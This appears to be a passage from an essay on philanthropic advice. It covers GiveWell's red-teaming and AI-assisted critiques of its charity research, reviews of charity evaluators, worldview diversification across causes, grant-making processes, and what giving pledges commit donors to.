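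The team found four mistakes that GiveWell thought it should already have caught, and ten further areas that needed more work. One mistake was taking data on disease and death at face value. GiveWell relied mainly on estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. For malaria deaths among under-fives in Chad, a United Nations group's estimate was about 2.5 times higher. Among the Nigerian states where the vaccination charity worked, those that looked worse in one source tended to look better in the other. GiveWell was using these figures to decide which states to fund.

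The other three mistakes were:

- underestimating how many people would get nets and other goods from elsewhere
- ignoring overlap between programmes that treat the same children
- talking too little to outside experts

The ten further areas included overcomplicated models, one of them 225 lines long, and weak checks on the data charities report about themselves.

GiveWell then measured the effect on its grants, which few organisations do. It had predicted that fixing the problems would lead it to make $5 million to $40 million in grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and to drop a similar amount. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, reports that the fixes led to roughly $37 million in additional grants, about 11% of that year's total of about $340 million, and prevented roughly $20 million in others.

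Most of the effect came from checking disease figures against more than one source. These checks led GiveWell to put more than $29 million into malaria programmes in Chad, renew a $5 million grant in Cameroon, and decide against renewing a $20 million net campaign in Anambra, Nigeria, where it had overestimated how much malaria there was. GiveWell credits the better data with preventing only about $14 million of grants, perhaps because it might have cut part of the Anambra campaign anyway.

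These are GiveWell's rough estimates of what it would have done otherwise, and it had an interest in finding the exercise worthwhile. They measure how much money moved, not how much more good it did, which depends on how much better the new grants are than the old ones. Even so, they are the best evidence on any of these methods, because GiveWell stated its forecast beforehand and can name the grants.

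A large correction to a model sometimes changed no grants. Based on trials from around 30 years ago, GiveWell had assumed that about 5% of people would get nets without its campaigns. It now thinks that 23% to 29% of under-fives in the four countries it examined would sleep under a net anyway. That made the campaigns 20% to 25% less cost-effective, but GiveWell still funded them.

After the team had finished, someone pointed out that it had also missed signs of publication bias in the vitamin A trials, meaning that studies with striking results may have been more likely to be published. GiveWell has since redone the estimate. In the trials, the supplements lowered the risk of death by 19% on average, but GiveWell expects a reduction of only 1% to 11% in the places it models today. It still rates its latest vitamin A grant at 25 times its benchmark, because it can now pick the places where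 the supplements are likely to do the most good.

Staff probably have an advantage over contest entrants because they know which grants are coming up and where the numbers are kept. In 2022 some entrants proposed changes very close to what GiveWell was already doing in a separate spreadsheet. Staff can also change the model themselves once they have won the argument.

### AI systems as critics

GiveWell cannot spare a team of five for every programme it funds, so from May to September 2025 it tested whether AI could do some of the work. In each test, an AI model first wrote a 15- to 20-page overview of the academic literature. Staff gave this and GiveWell's own research to a second model, and told it to generate 20 to 30 criticisms, check whether the research already covered each one, and keep the best 15 or so. Researchers then reviewed the list, which took an hour of the roughly 75 minutes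 of staff time spent on each report.

According to GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025), about 15% of the AI's criticisms were useful. The rest rested on misunderstandings of the research or seemed unlikely to affect the result. The AI sometimes supported a reasonable worry with invented evidence, such as 2024 focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place. Its estimates of how much a problem mattered also had no sound basis, possibly because it could not work with GiveWell's large spreadsheets.

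Across six areas of grantmaking, researchers judged 17 of the model's criticisms worth pursuing, but only six were new to GiveWell. One was that children enter malnutrition treatment when they are at their thinnest, so some would gain weight without it, and a before-and-after comparison overstates the treatment's effect. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate. Another was that floods cloud drinking water and weaken chlorine. GiveWell already knew about the other 11, but they were not in the model's materials, which suggests that the model can find real problems.

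The models did best where GiveWell had done the least reading. For syphilis, the literature search turned up studies that researchers had not yet examined, but for bed nets the models found very little new. GiveWell decided to use AI critics selectively and did not expect them to cause major changes in its grants. Brendan Phillips, who answered questions about the work for GiveWell, acknowledged that nobody had rigorously compared the 75 minutes with the same time spent reading the literature. He thought AI criticism was worthwhile for neglected subjects, and expected a first pass to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026.

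The tests used models that are now more than a year old, so the failures they found are a poor guide to what AI critics can do today. By December 2025 GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30% of criticisms were relevant. *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem*, written in 2026 by a developer outside GiveWell, describes a rival system that splits the job among several AI agents. One agent only checks claims and citations, and another runs GiveWell's actual spreadsheet. Running the system on water chlorination cost about $30, and 28 of its 31 criticisms passed its own checks.

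That 90% figure is not comparable with GiveWell's 15% or 30%, which are the shares of criticisms that GiveWell's researchers found useful. The developer acknowledged that the checks might be too lenient, and a reader pointed out that the system used a different company's model, which might explain any improvement. GiveWell replied that it had since built its own multi-agent system that works better than its published method.

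In a podcast recorded in August 2026, GiveWell said it had trained an AI model that, with human oversight, catches errors in its cost-effectiveness models that staff used to find by tedious checking. It reported "more limited success" in using AI to find weaknesses in the research itself. Spreadsheets are easier to check because a formula is usually either right or wrong.

### Evaluating the evaluators

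GiveWell chose the judges in its contest, the staff on its red team and the prompts for its AI critics. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities and advises them where to give, reviews evaluators from outside. It says it cannot assess individual charities itself because there are more than a million in the United States alone. It has to rely on evaluators, and since 2023 it has investigated which ones it should rely on.

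Its researchers request information from an evaluator and identify the questions they need to answer to decide whether to rely on it. They show those questions to the evaluator, sometimes revise them, and investigate until they can justify a decision. Each organisation got only about 10 researcher-days on average in the 2023 and 2024 rounds, including planning and correspondence, and about 20 in 2025.

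The reviews have changed which funds Giving What We Can recommends. In 2023 it dropped several charities that it had listed on the recommendation of evaluators it had never examined. Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024) reports that it declined to recommend the global health fund of Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on giving. The fund aimed for grants at least ten times as good as GiveDirectly's cash, but Giving What We Can found errors and poorly justified inputs in some of the fund's calculations that could put grants below that standard. The senior researcher who ran the fund had also just left.

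Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses charities that help animals, runs a grants programme that narrowly missed a recommendation from Giving What We Can in 2023. By 2024 the programme was choosing its grants better and giving more weight to neglected countries, and Giving What We Can began sending the programme half of its own animal welfare fund.

GiveWell passed Giving What We Can's review in 2023 and again in 2025, when the reviewers checked its work on one top charity and two other grants. *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) found progress in all three areas where Giving What We Can had earlier asked for improvement, including the handling of uncertainty. GiveWell is the only global health evaluator that Giving What We Can relies on, and it receives all of the organisation's global health fund, so a failing grade would have left Giving What We Can with no vetted replacement.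 That is a reason to want a second reviewer, though it doesn't show that the review was soft. Some of the reviews are also getting old. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) lists five evaluators and funds that Giving What We Can relies on, and Giving What We Can's reports on three of them date from 2023.

### Did anyone correct a value?

Nearly all the corrections these critics made were to evidence, modelling or working practice. All 14 problems GiveWell's red team found were of these kinds. The AI critics had instructions to look for weak evidence, faulty methods and practical obstacles, but none to ask whether GiveWell was pursuing the right outcomes. Entrants to both AI-risk contests were asked for probabilities.

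The 2022 contest is a partial exception, because GiveWell's moral weights are part of its models and so entrants could criticise them. Two of the eight honourable mentions went to entries about the weights. Tanae Rao and Ricky Huang wrote on hard problems in GiveWell's approach, and Trevor Woolley and Ethan Ligon argued that its weights undervalue giving money to the poor. GiveWell didn't estimate what either entry would change. When Isabel Arjmand of GiveWell posted the results on a forum for effective altruists, one reader was disappointed not to see deeper reflection on more fundamental criticisms. The discussion that followed was about whether economic growth would do more good than health programmes, and whether outside charity props up bad governments. These are also mostly questions of fact, though they are much harder to answer than how much a net costs.

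Giving What We Can examines values mainly to decide whether they are reasonable enough to rely on. In 2023 it noted how much subjective judgment GiveWell uses to compare saving lives with improving them, and said that reasonable people could reach other conclusions. It still recommended GiveWell because it thought the approach was justified well enough and, as it wrote in 2025, suited a range of plausible outlooks among donors who care about near-term human health.

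Giving What We Can's review of the Happier Lives Institute, the evaluator whose deworming critique had prompted GiveWell's contest, took the same approach. The institute serves donors who care much more about improving lives than saving them. Giving What We Can accepted that priority and looked for mistakes in the institute's work. When it applied assumptions from one of the institute's recent reports to the institute's own evaluation of bed nets, the nets did about as well as the charities the institute recommends, though the estimate was highly uncertain. This was a reason not to rely on the institute yet.

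Outside reviewers sometimes assess a value judgment directly. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, organised three evaluations of a report on GiveWell's discount rate, the rate at which it marks down future benefits. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the evaluators agreed with GiveWell that a benefit should not count for less just because it comes later. They disagreed over how quickly extra money loses its value as people grow richer, and over how to discount health.

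Critics find it easier to correct facts than values, partly because facts can be checked. GiveWell could compare one estimate of child deaths in Chad with another, but it had no dataset against which to check the value it placed on a child's life. The big change to its moral weights came from the IDinsight survey, not from a critic. A donor who follows an adviser whose work is thoroughly criticised is therefore well protected against bad data, but much less so against values the donor would reject on reflection, and has to examine the adviser's values before choosing.

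The organisers' choice of question also limits which criticisms can win. Someone could have accepted all of the Future Fund's probabilities and still thought the Fund gave too much weight to people who do not yet exist. If they were right, the Fund was misdirecting money just as surely as if its 15% estimate had been wrong, but their argument could not have won any of the largest prizes.

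## How donors commission research on which causes to support

Moral weights are already hard to check when a donor is choosing between health programmes, and they are harder to check when the donor is comparing whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming and AI risk. Researchers call such comparisons cause prioritization. Some donors pay for this research because they have not settled on a cause, and the researchers have to take a view on whose interests count.

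### How Tuna and Moskovitz came to pay for advice

According to Cha, Tuna cites *The Life You Can Save*, by the philosopher Peter Singer, as the catalyst for the couple's approach. Singer argues in it that many people in rich countries could give at little cost to themselves. In 2011 Tuna left her job as a newspaper reporter to work on their giving full-time, and began listing possible causes in an online document, including malaria, microfinance, marijuana policy and the arts.

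She also spent about a year talking to major philanthropists, charity staff and advisers. She joined GiveWell's board in April 2011, and that December she announced substantial grants from Good Ventures to the charities GiveWell rated highest. Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, reported that she found GiveWell closest to her values and that its research seemed to her at least as good as any foundation research she had seen. He was not a neutral source, but her later actions support his account.

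By June 2012 GiveWell and Good Ventures planned to "act as a single team". They kept one list of priorities and divided the research between them. If someone asked Tuna for money in an area that GiveWell handled, she would pass the request to GiveWell rather than judge it herself. Each organisation still had full authority over its own money, so if they could not agree, each would decide separately. Karnofsky wrote that this had not yet happened.

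The joint research began as GiveWell Labs and later became the Open Philanthropy Project. In 2014 Tuna was one of four people working on it full-time, so she helped write the advice she later followed. This gave her a better grasp of the arguments than most donors get, but it also makes it hard to say how much of the result came from outsiders.

### From a long list to a grant

Before choosing causes, GiveWell's staff looked at what 82 foundations were funding. Climate change was moderately popular. Two foundations worked on nuclear weapons, one on biological threats, and none on any other global catastrophe. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that he knew of no established philanthropist who listed all the causes they might work on and then chose by potential impact and by how little other donors were doing.

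Tuna's list eventually grew to hundreds of entries. For a "shallow" investigation of a topic, a researcher would phone a few experts and read a few papers. Asteroids, the couple's early idea, did not get past this stage. The researchers learned that NASA already tracks the big ones, and they estimated a 1 in 100 million chance of a strike on the scale of the one that killed the dinosaurs.

They judged each cause by three criteria, which Coefficient Giving still uses. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. A problem is neglected if other donors, businesses and governments pay it little attention, and tractable if more money could lead to real progress. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* illustrates neglectedness by comparing cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer causes about eight times as many deaths but gets about 100 times as much research funding,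 over $80 billion a year against $800 million. Because cancer gets roughly 12 times as much funding per death, a funder who cares about both diseases should look closely at tuberculosis, even though cancer is the larger problem.

Importance, neglectedness and tractability are rough stand-ins for cost-effectiveness, and they overlap. A contributor to a forum for effective altruists points out in *The important neglected tractable framework* that a problem can stay both serious and easy to make progress on because people neglect it. An assessor may then count neglect three times, so that most of the case for the cause is that few people work on it.

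Promising causes get a deeper investigation, in which a researcher reviews the literature, drafts a strategy and sometimes makes a few trial grants to find out whether the field has enough opportunities above the funding bar. In 2014 this could take months and involve conversations with as many as 50 people. If the field passes, Coefficient Giving commits money for several years and hires a specialist to run the fund, because newcomers often can't see the best opportunities. It will stay out of some fields if it cannot find the right person. The specialist looks for grants to make, and the organisation periodically reviews whether to expand the fund, spin it out or wind it down.

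Lead exposure did well on all three criteria. Lead poisoning causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, yet before 2024 philanthropists spent only about $10 million to $15 million a year on it, while malaria and tuberculosis, with similar burdens, drew a hundred times more. Bangladesh's success with turmeric suggested that governments could act cheaply. Even so, the Lead Exposure Action Fund opened only after the five-year delay that Tuna regrets. The fund spent $42 million in its first year, more than tripling philanthropic spending on lead. The criteria gave the staff good reason to act but did not help them decide how long to wait for better data.

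Experience has also changed how the staff use the criteria. They originally chose criminal justice reform in the United States largely for its tractability, and Tuna saw an opportunity because both parties were interested in imprisoning fewer people. Coefficient Giving now gives more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, because a cause that looks hopeless in its second year may become tractable by its fifth. Its example is the campaign to build more housing in American cities, which it backed early and which has since won major reforms in New York and California. This is weak evidence for the new weighting, because funders tend to remember the unlikely projects that succeeded, but political change is hard to forecast.

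### Deciding who counts

Scoring a problem's importance requires deciding whose suffering to include. In 2012 GiveWell left out animals. Karnofsky explained that its staff were primarily interested in humanitarian giving and did not think animal welfare was closely enough connected to humanitarian values. His reason concerned the staff's values, not whether chickens can feel or how much helping them costs, so new facts about farms would not have addressed it.

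In *Worldview Diversification* (December 2016), Karnofsky compared malaria nets, which cost about $100 for each year of life saved, with campaigns that press companies to stop keeping hens in cages. Open Philanthropy estimated that these campaigns spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, or one hen-year for a cent. Someone who values a hen's year as highly as a person's should therefore think the campaigns about 10,000 times as good as the nets. Someone who values a person's year 100 times as highly should still think them 100 times as good, and someone who thinks hens do not suffer in any way that matters should think them worthless.

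Open Philanthropy also published a long report on which beings matter morally for their own sake. Its author estimated the probability that various species are conscious in a way he cared about, but was not comfortable publishing even rough guesses at how much each animal matters relative to a person. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy found "no compelling reason to dismiss animals' suffering" in the report, according to Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, and they expected to recommend a substantial allocation to farm animals.

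This was at least partly a moral correction. Facts about campaigns made the case for helping hens look much stronger, but the advisers had also dropped their earlier reason for setting animals aside. It is less clear how far Tuna and Moskovitz changed their own minds, because the reason given in 2012 was about GiveWell's staff, and the couple had not settled beforehand whose interests to serve.

Tuna seems to have needed no persuading to care about future people. She told Cha in 2014 that she wanted to think about people who will be alive in the future as well as those alive today. When outsiders pressed the point in a public discussion of *A long run perspective on strategic cause selection*, she wrote that Good Ventures and GiveWell already "care deeply about protecting the long-term trajectory of civilization". She still needed evidence from advisers about which threats were serious and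 what money could do about them.

### A worked budget

By 2016, the staff of Open Philanthropy thought there were several plausible answers to the question of who counts morally, and they did not want to rely on just one. Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. A worldview may combine moral beliefs with beliefs about facts and about how to reason. Worldview diversification means dividing a budget among several worldviews instead of spending it all according to the one judged most likely or the one with the highest expected value.

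Suppose a donor has $100 million. She gives a 50% chance to the view that only people alive today count. She gives 20% to the view that animals count too, and that a year of a hen's life is worth 1% of a year of a person's. She gives 30% to the view that future people count as much as present ones but animals don't count.

If a donor spends $100 million on malaria nets at $100 per year of life, she buys a million years of human life. If she spends it on hens instead, at Karnofsky's figures, she buys 10 billion hen-years, equivalent to 100 million human years if animals count and to nothing if they do not. For catastrophic risk, she has to invent the numbers. Suppose $100 million would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and that humanity would otherwise continue for 125,000 years with eight billion people alive at a time. Extinction would then mean losing a quadrillion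 years of life, so the expected gain is a billion years. If only people alive today count, and they have 40 years left on average, the gain is about 320,000 years.

To maximise expected value, the donor multiplies each gain by her confidence in the view behind it. This gives 1 million years for nets, 20 million for hens and about 300 million for catastrophic risk, so she should put the whole $100 million into preventing catastrophe, even if her confidence that future people count were as low as 3%.

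If she instead divides the money in proportion to her confidence, she spends $50 million on nets, $20 million on hens and $30 million on catastrophic risk. The table gives the result in years of human life, or the equivalent, assuming each dollar spent in a field does as much good as the one before.

| If this view is right | Everything on catastrophic risk | Split 50/20/30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only people alive today count | 0.32 million | 0.6 million |
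| Animals count too | 0.32 million | 20.6 million |
| Future people count too | 1,000 million | 300 million |

Averaged over the donor's uncertainty, the split achieves about 95 million years, compared with 300 million without it, so she gives up more than two-thirds of the expected good. In return, she does nearly twice as much good if only present people count, and over 60 times as much if animals count.

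Diminishing returns make the split look better. Karnofsky guessed that in fields such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. If so, $30 million would achieve about 70% of what $100 million would for catastrophic risk, and the split would achieve about three-quarters of the expected good. He also gave an example where splitting does more good. Suppose a given sum does one unit of good in each of nine causes and five units in a tenth. Spreading ten such sums across the ten causes yields 14 units, while putting all ten into the best cause yields only 10, because ten times the money does twice the good. But he conceded that this reasoning fails when one worldview offers opportunities that are orders of magnitude better, as catastrophic risk does for the donor above.

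Open Philanthropy's January 2018 update set out rough plans rather than a strict formula for allocating its money. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of all available capital for work aimed at the long-term future and about 10% for "straightforward charity", which would probably mean GiveWell's recommendations. It wanted to spend at least $50 million a year on policy and at least as much on scientific research, and it left the share for animals open. Staff might enter their own estimates, discuss their differences and take the medians, much as GiveWell's staff once did with moral weights. The funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

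### Is the split arbitrary?

The expected-value calculation above measures everything in human years, and Open Philanthropy pointed out that a different unit can reverse the answer. Suppose a donor is evenly torn between counting a hen's year as 1% of a person's and counting it as nothing. If she averages in human years, a hen's year is worth 0.5% of a person's, and the hen campaigns come out 50 times as good as nets. If she averages in hen-years, a person's year is worth 100 on one view and a huge number, say a billion, on the other. The average is then about 500 million, and nets come out 50,000 times as good as the campaigns, even though her beliefs are the same. In the update, Open Philanthropy found the human unit more intuitive but had no clear principle for choosing it.

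Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* divides funding among worldviews mainly by how credible each one seems, without comparing them on a common scale. The organisation admits that this approach rests on a controversial position in moral philosophy and will not do the most good by any single standard.

Another argument for splitting a fortune among worldviews appeals to fairness. If people with different values made a deal before any of them knew who would end up rich, they might well agree that whoever got the fortune should spend some of it on what each of the others cared about most. If Karnofsky's guess about diminishing returns is right, the rich person would give up at most half of what she could have achieved for her own favourite cause, and the others would gain enormously. Good Ventures compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to share the winnings. However,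 nobody made this deal, and it is unclear who should be included in it. Most people hold religious or national loyalties that are absent from Coefficient Giving's worldviews, and they would presumably have bargained for something too.

A very large funder also has good practical reasons to keep several programmes going. With staff in several fields, it can move money quickly after a change of mind like the one about AI risk that Karnofsky described in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). It can also advise donors who lean towards different worldviews. These reasons have little force for someone giving $100,000 a year, and Karnofsky did not recommend that such a donor diversify at all.

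None of these arguments yields a particular set of shares, and Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula. The number of worldviews is also a matter of judgment. The 2018 update listed three as especially salient. Coefficient Giving now works with four, because it treats scientific and technological progress as a separate worldview alongside global health, catastrophic risk and animals. Anyone who divides money by worldview can change the shares by redrawing the boundaries. The old shares have also been a poor guide to current spending. In 2026 about half of Coefficient Giving's expected grants follow GiveWell's recommendations, compared with the 10% that staff once had in mind, though the 10% referred to the whole fortune and not to any one year.

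Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and critic of effective altruist funders, makes a more technical objection in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023). He argues that separate budgets put inconsistent relative values on the same things, and that rearranging the grants may then produce strictly better results. Suppose the budget for human welfare pays for a poultry scheme that puts millions of hens in cages and is only slightly better for poor families than the next-best grant. The managers of the animal budget might pay to expand the next-best grant if it were funded instead of the poultry scheme. Both sides would gain, but managers who measure value differently may never notice the opportunity.

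Trades of this kind would repair the flaw, though Sempere regards them as hacks and suspects a deeper problem. Open Philanthropy had already seen the need for them. Its 2018 update described a hypothetical $1 million grant that would give people two million extra years of healthy life, about a thousand times better than the usual grant for human welfare. At the example's exchange rate, ordinary hen campaigns would still have done more than twice as much good for the same money. Open Philanthropy's staff thought a funder should generally make such a grant anyway, giving up an ordinary amount of good by one worldview's standards for an extraordinary amount by another's.

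Splitting a budget is arbitrary, but so is maximising expected value, because the donor has to pick a unit and that choice can determine the whole allocation. Splitting also has an advantage for a donor who wants moral correction, because a persuasive moral argument can shift part of a divided budget, whereas it usually shifts none of a concentrated one and occasionally shifts all of it. If the donor in the worked budget hears a good argument and cuts her confidence in the future-people view from 30% to 10%, she moves $20 million under the split, but she still gives every dollar to catastrophic risk if she maximises expected value.

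### Several recommenders and one funder

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gets advice through grant rounds that the Survival and Flourishing Fund runs for him. In each round, about a dozen people, known as recommenders, judge applications separately. According to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), each recommender enters a curve for each applicant showing how much good an extra dollar would do as the grant grows. Tallinn enters similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.

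Software combines the answers. In 2021, the fund's software simulated giving out money $1,000 at a time. It assigned each $1,000 to a recommender, then to the applicant whose next dollar was worth most according to that recommender's curves. Suppose one recommender has $150,000 to direct. She thinks the first dollar to charity X is worth 10 points, with the value of each further dollar falling steadily to zero at $200,000. She thinks the first dollar to charity Y is worth 5 points, with the value falling steadily to zero at $100,000. The first $100,000 all goes to X. By then another dollar to either charity is worth 5 points, and both values fall at the same rate, so the charities split the remaining $50,000 equally. X finishes with $125,000 and Y with $25,000.

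If a second recommender thinks X is worthless, they will not direct any money there, but X keeps its $125,000. The designers intended this because they wanted to fund things that at least one recommender is excited about, rather than things that everybody can tolerate. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute got a recommendation of $119,000, all of it from one group of three recommenders, even though more than one participant wanted to disown the grant publicly. In the 2025 round the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of AI, got about $1.6 million, 97% of it from one group. Since 2024 the fund has also allocated a small share of the money through a simulated recommender whose curves average everyone else's.

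Letting a single recommender decide on a grant protects unusual ideas better than a committee vote would. It also means that one recommender's mistake can move a lot of money, because colleagues can stop her only by persuading her.

Tallinn keeps the final say. He picks the recommenders, decides how far to defer to each of them, and can adjust the final amounts or make grants that the process did not endorse. Still, the advice does seem to influence him. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommendations, compared with an estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The group that focused on how AI might threaten or strengthen freedom had an expected budget of $2 million to $4 million but directed about $14 million.

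The recommenders have less influence over Tallinn's aims. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, describes their job as judging how worthwhile each donation would be according to Tallinn's own charitable goals. This invites them to correct his view of the evidence. The rules also allow a recommender to make a moral case to Tallinn in conversation, but the process has no place to record it.

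Moral judgment has more influence on the design of a funding round. For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds for animal welfare, climate change and human self-enhancement. Each had its own expert recommenders and an estimated $2 million to $4 million, compared with $10 million to $20 million for the main group of recommenders. The fund justified the animal round by saying that it was highly confident animals are sentient and that people should extend to them the compassion they would want for themselves. Tallinn and the organisers made this moral decision before any recommender read an application.

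### One adviser and many donors

Most rich people will not build a research organisation or recruit a dozen recommenders, but an adviser can spread the cost of research across many clients. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, mainly on catastrophic risks such as those from AI and pandemics. Founders Pledge serves entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of what they make when they sell their companies, and it researches several causes for them. Other donors fund some of this work. Tallinn's 2024 round, for example, included a recommendation of $522,000 for Longview.

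In November 2025, Coefficient Giving began offering free advice to anyone planning to give a significant amount. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it would be "a little bit more opinionated" than other philanthropic consultants about where a dollar goes furthest, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). Berger reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that funding from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025.

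Some of these donors care more about avoiding duplicated effort than about reconsidering their aims. Anna McKelvey joined the pooled effort on lead with her husband Jim, a co-founder of the payments company Square. She told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that giving with others means they don't have to compete for talented staff or "reinvent any wheels". Donors to a pooled fund let specialists choose the grants but still choose the fund themselves, and that choice involves most of the moral judgment. An adviser that works on only a few causes has also made part of that judgment before a client arrives.

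Coefficient Giving says that some donors ask how to divide their money across its whole portfolio, and its advisers then have to raise the question of how much animals or future people matter. But it tells donors with strong convictions that giving within a single area can make sense. An adviser who depends on clients has good reason to be tactful, since a donor who feels lectured can leave. Good Ventures could leave too, though Tuna would be leaving an organisation she helped to found.

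Berger does not want to drop unpopular causes to make the advice easier to sell. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that seeming weird is a drawback, but that philanthropy is the right way to fund causes with a strong ethical argument and no majority support. Coefficient Giving has supported work on shrimp welfare. A client who came for help with malaria can find no fault in the case for shrimp and still give everything to malaria.

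## What a giving pledge commits a donor to

A donor is free to ignore even excellent advice. A pledge takes away some of that freedom, because she promises, usually in public, to give in a certain way. If she later does something else, she breaks her word.

How much freedom a donor gives up depends on what she promises. A pledge can set the amount she gives and a principle for choosing where the money goes. It can also let someone else hold her to the promise, by complaining or going to court. The most famous pledge among the very rich sets only an amount.

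### Three pledges

Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates founded the Giving Pledge in 2010. It is open to people who are worth at least $1 billion, or would be if they had not given so much away. According to the Giving Pledge's *Frequently asked questions*, signers promise to give the majority of their wealth to charitable causes, during their lifetimes or in their wills. Gifts to a signer's own foundation count, but political donations do not. By November 2025, the pledge had more than 250 signers from 30 countries.

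The Giving Pledge names no cause and encourages signers to support issues that inspire them personally. Tuna and Moskovitz got similar advice when they started out, and it did not help them much. The organisation says it does not oversee anyone's giving. An earlier edition of the Giving Pledge's *Frequently Asked Questions* described the promise as a moral commitment, not a legally binding one.

Giving What We Can, which reviews charity evaluators, also runs a pledge whose members promise 10% of their income to highly effective charities, for life or until they retire. Members can also pledge a share of their wealth. Giving What We Can's *Is a 10% Pledge with wealth a lifetime commitment?* recommends that version to people who want to commit for life, because the money people live on changes as they age. Neither version is legally binding.

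Through Founders Pledge, entrepreneurs promise to donate a share of what they personally make from selling their company. The promise can be legally binding, and they decide where the money goes.

| Pledge | How much | By what principle | Who can hold the donor to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giving Pledge | At least half of one's wealth, by death | None | Nobody, apart from critics and the press |
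| Giving What We Can | 10% of income until retirement | Highly effective charities | The member, and anyone she has told |
| Founders Pledge | A chosen share of the proceeds of a sale | None, though advice is on offer | A court, if the promise is legally binding |

A founder with a salary of $300,000 and shares worth $1 billion would owe very different sums under these pledges. Under Giving What We Can's income pledge, she would owe $30,000 a year, or $900,000 over 30 years. If she had promised 10% of her proceeds through Founders Pledge, she would owe $100 million when she sold her shares, and nothing if the company failed first. Under the Giving Pledge, she would owe at least $500 million, but she could give it all in her will. An income pledge is a large commitment for a teacher but a tiny one for someone whose fortune is in shares, which is a good reason to have a version that includes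 wealth.

### Why promise in advance

People make promises like these partly because they expect to change. Someone who feels generous at 30 may suspect she will be less generous at 50, once she is used to being rich. By promising now, she makes it harder for herself to keep the money later.

Suppose a founder plans to give away $5 million when she sells her company. The gift is worth $8 million to her today, but she suspects that by the time of the sale it will be worth only $3 million to her and she will keep the money. If she announces the gift now, backing out will also embarrass her. If she would pay $1 million to avoid that embarrassment, giving is worth $4 million to her and she still keeps the money. If she would pay $3 million, giving is worth $6 million and she gives. Announcing the gift therefore works only if she would pay at least $2 million to avoid the embarrassment. Under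 a binding contract, she owes the $5 million whatever she has come to think of the gift.

Fear of embarrassment is less likely to hold donors to very large pledges, because the sum at stake grows with the fortune while the embarrassment probably grows much more slowly. Someone who would pay $3 million to avoid a reputation for breaking promises has a strong extra reason to hand over $5 million, but hardly any extra reason to hand over $5 billion. Famous people have more reputation to lose, but surely not a thousand times more. Legal enforcement therefore matters most for the largest pledges, which donors tend to leave non-binding. For example, the seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged 80% of their equity, but their promises are revocable and not legally binding, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

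Founders Pledge asks people to promise money before they have it, when promising is easier. The Giving Pledge admits people only after they have become billionaires, by which time many will have got used to having the money.

Billionaires are seldom tempted to spend the money they pledge, but giving it away means losing control of it. In his pledge letter, *My Philanthropic Pledge* (2010), Buffett wrote that his family would give up nothing they needed or wanted. He thought people who put money in a collection plate gave up more, since they went without films and dinners out. The Giving Pledge lets signers put off the loss of control until death, or avoid it by giving to a foundation they run.

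A serious objection to binding oneself at all is that the older self may know better. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens would lead him astray. A donor cannot know beforehand whether selfishness or a good argument will change her mind in ten years. If she has bound herself to a particular charity, she has committed not to act on either.

### Amounts and principles

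A signer of the Giving Pledge could put half his fortune into a concert hall and then read convincing evidence that the same money, spent on malaria nets, would have saved tens of thousands of children. The evidence might move him to act, but his pledge would give him no reason to, since he has already kept it. A pledge of an amount can keep a donor from becoming stingy, and it may add a great deal of money to charity, but it doesn't correct mistakes about where to give, because no fact about what the money achieves could show that he had broken it.

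A pledge to follow a principle can oblige a donor to change where she gives when she learns something new. Suppose a member of Giving What We Can sends $20,000 a year to a charity she believes is highly effective, and then learns that its main programme doesn't work. If she carries on as before, she is no longer doing what she promised. Her pledge resembles the *de dicto* motive of wanting whatever is best, because it commits her to charities that meet a standard rather than to any particular charity.

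A pledge to give effectively can also allow moral correction, but it doesn't require it. "Effective" means good at achieving some aim, and people disagree about the aim. A member who becomes convinced that the suffering of hens matters can move her money to animal charities and still keep her promise, but so can a member who hears the same argument, dismisses it, and goes on funding vaccines.

A Giving What We Can member decides for herself whether her donations meet the pledge, which is an obvious weakness. If she decides that her old university is a highly effective charity, she is probably wrong, but no one can prove that she has broken her word. Outside reviews help a little. When Giving What We Can stopped listing several charities in 2023, members who had relied on the list had a reason to reconsider where they gave. A signer of the Giving Pledge might hear similar news at a learning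 session organised by its staff, or from experts they introduce him to, but he would remain as free as before to decide where to give.

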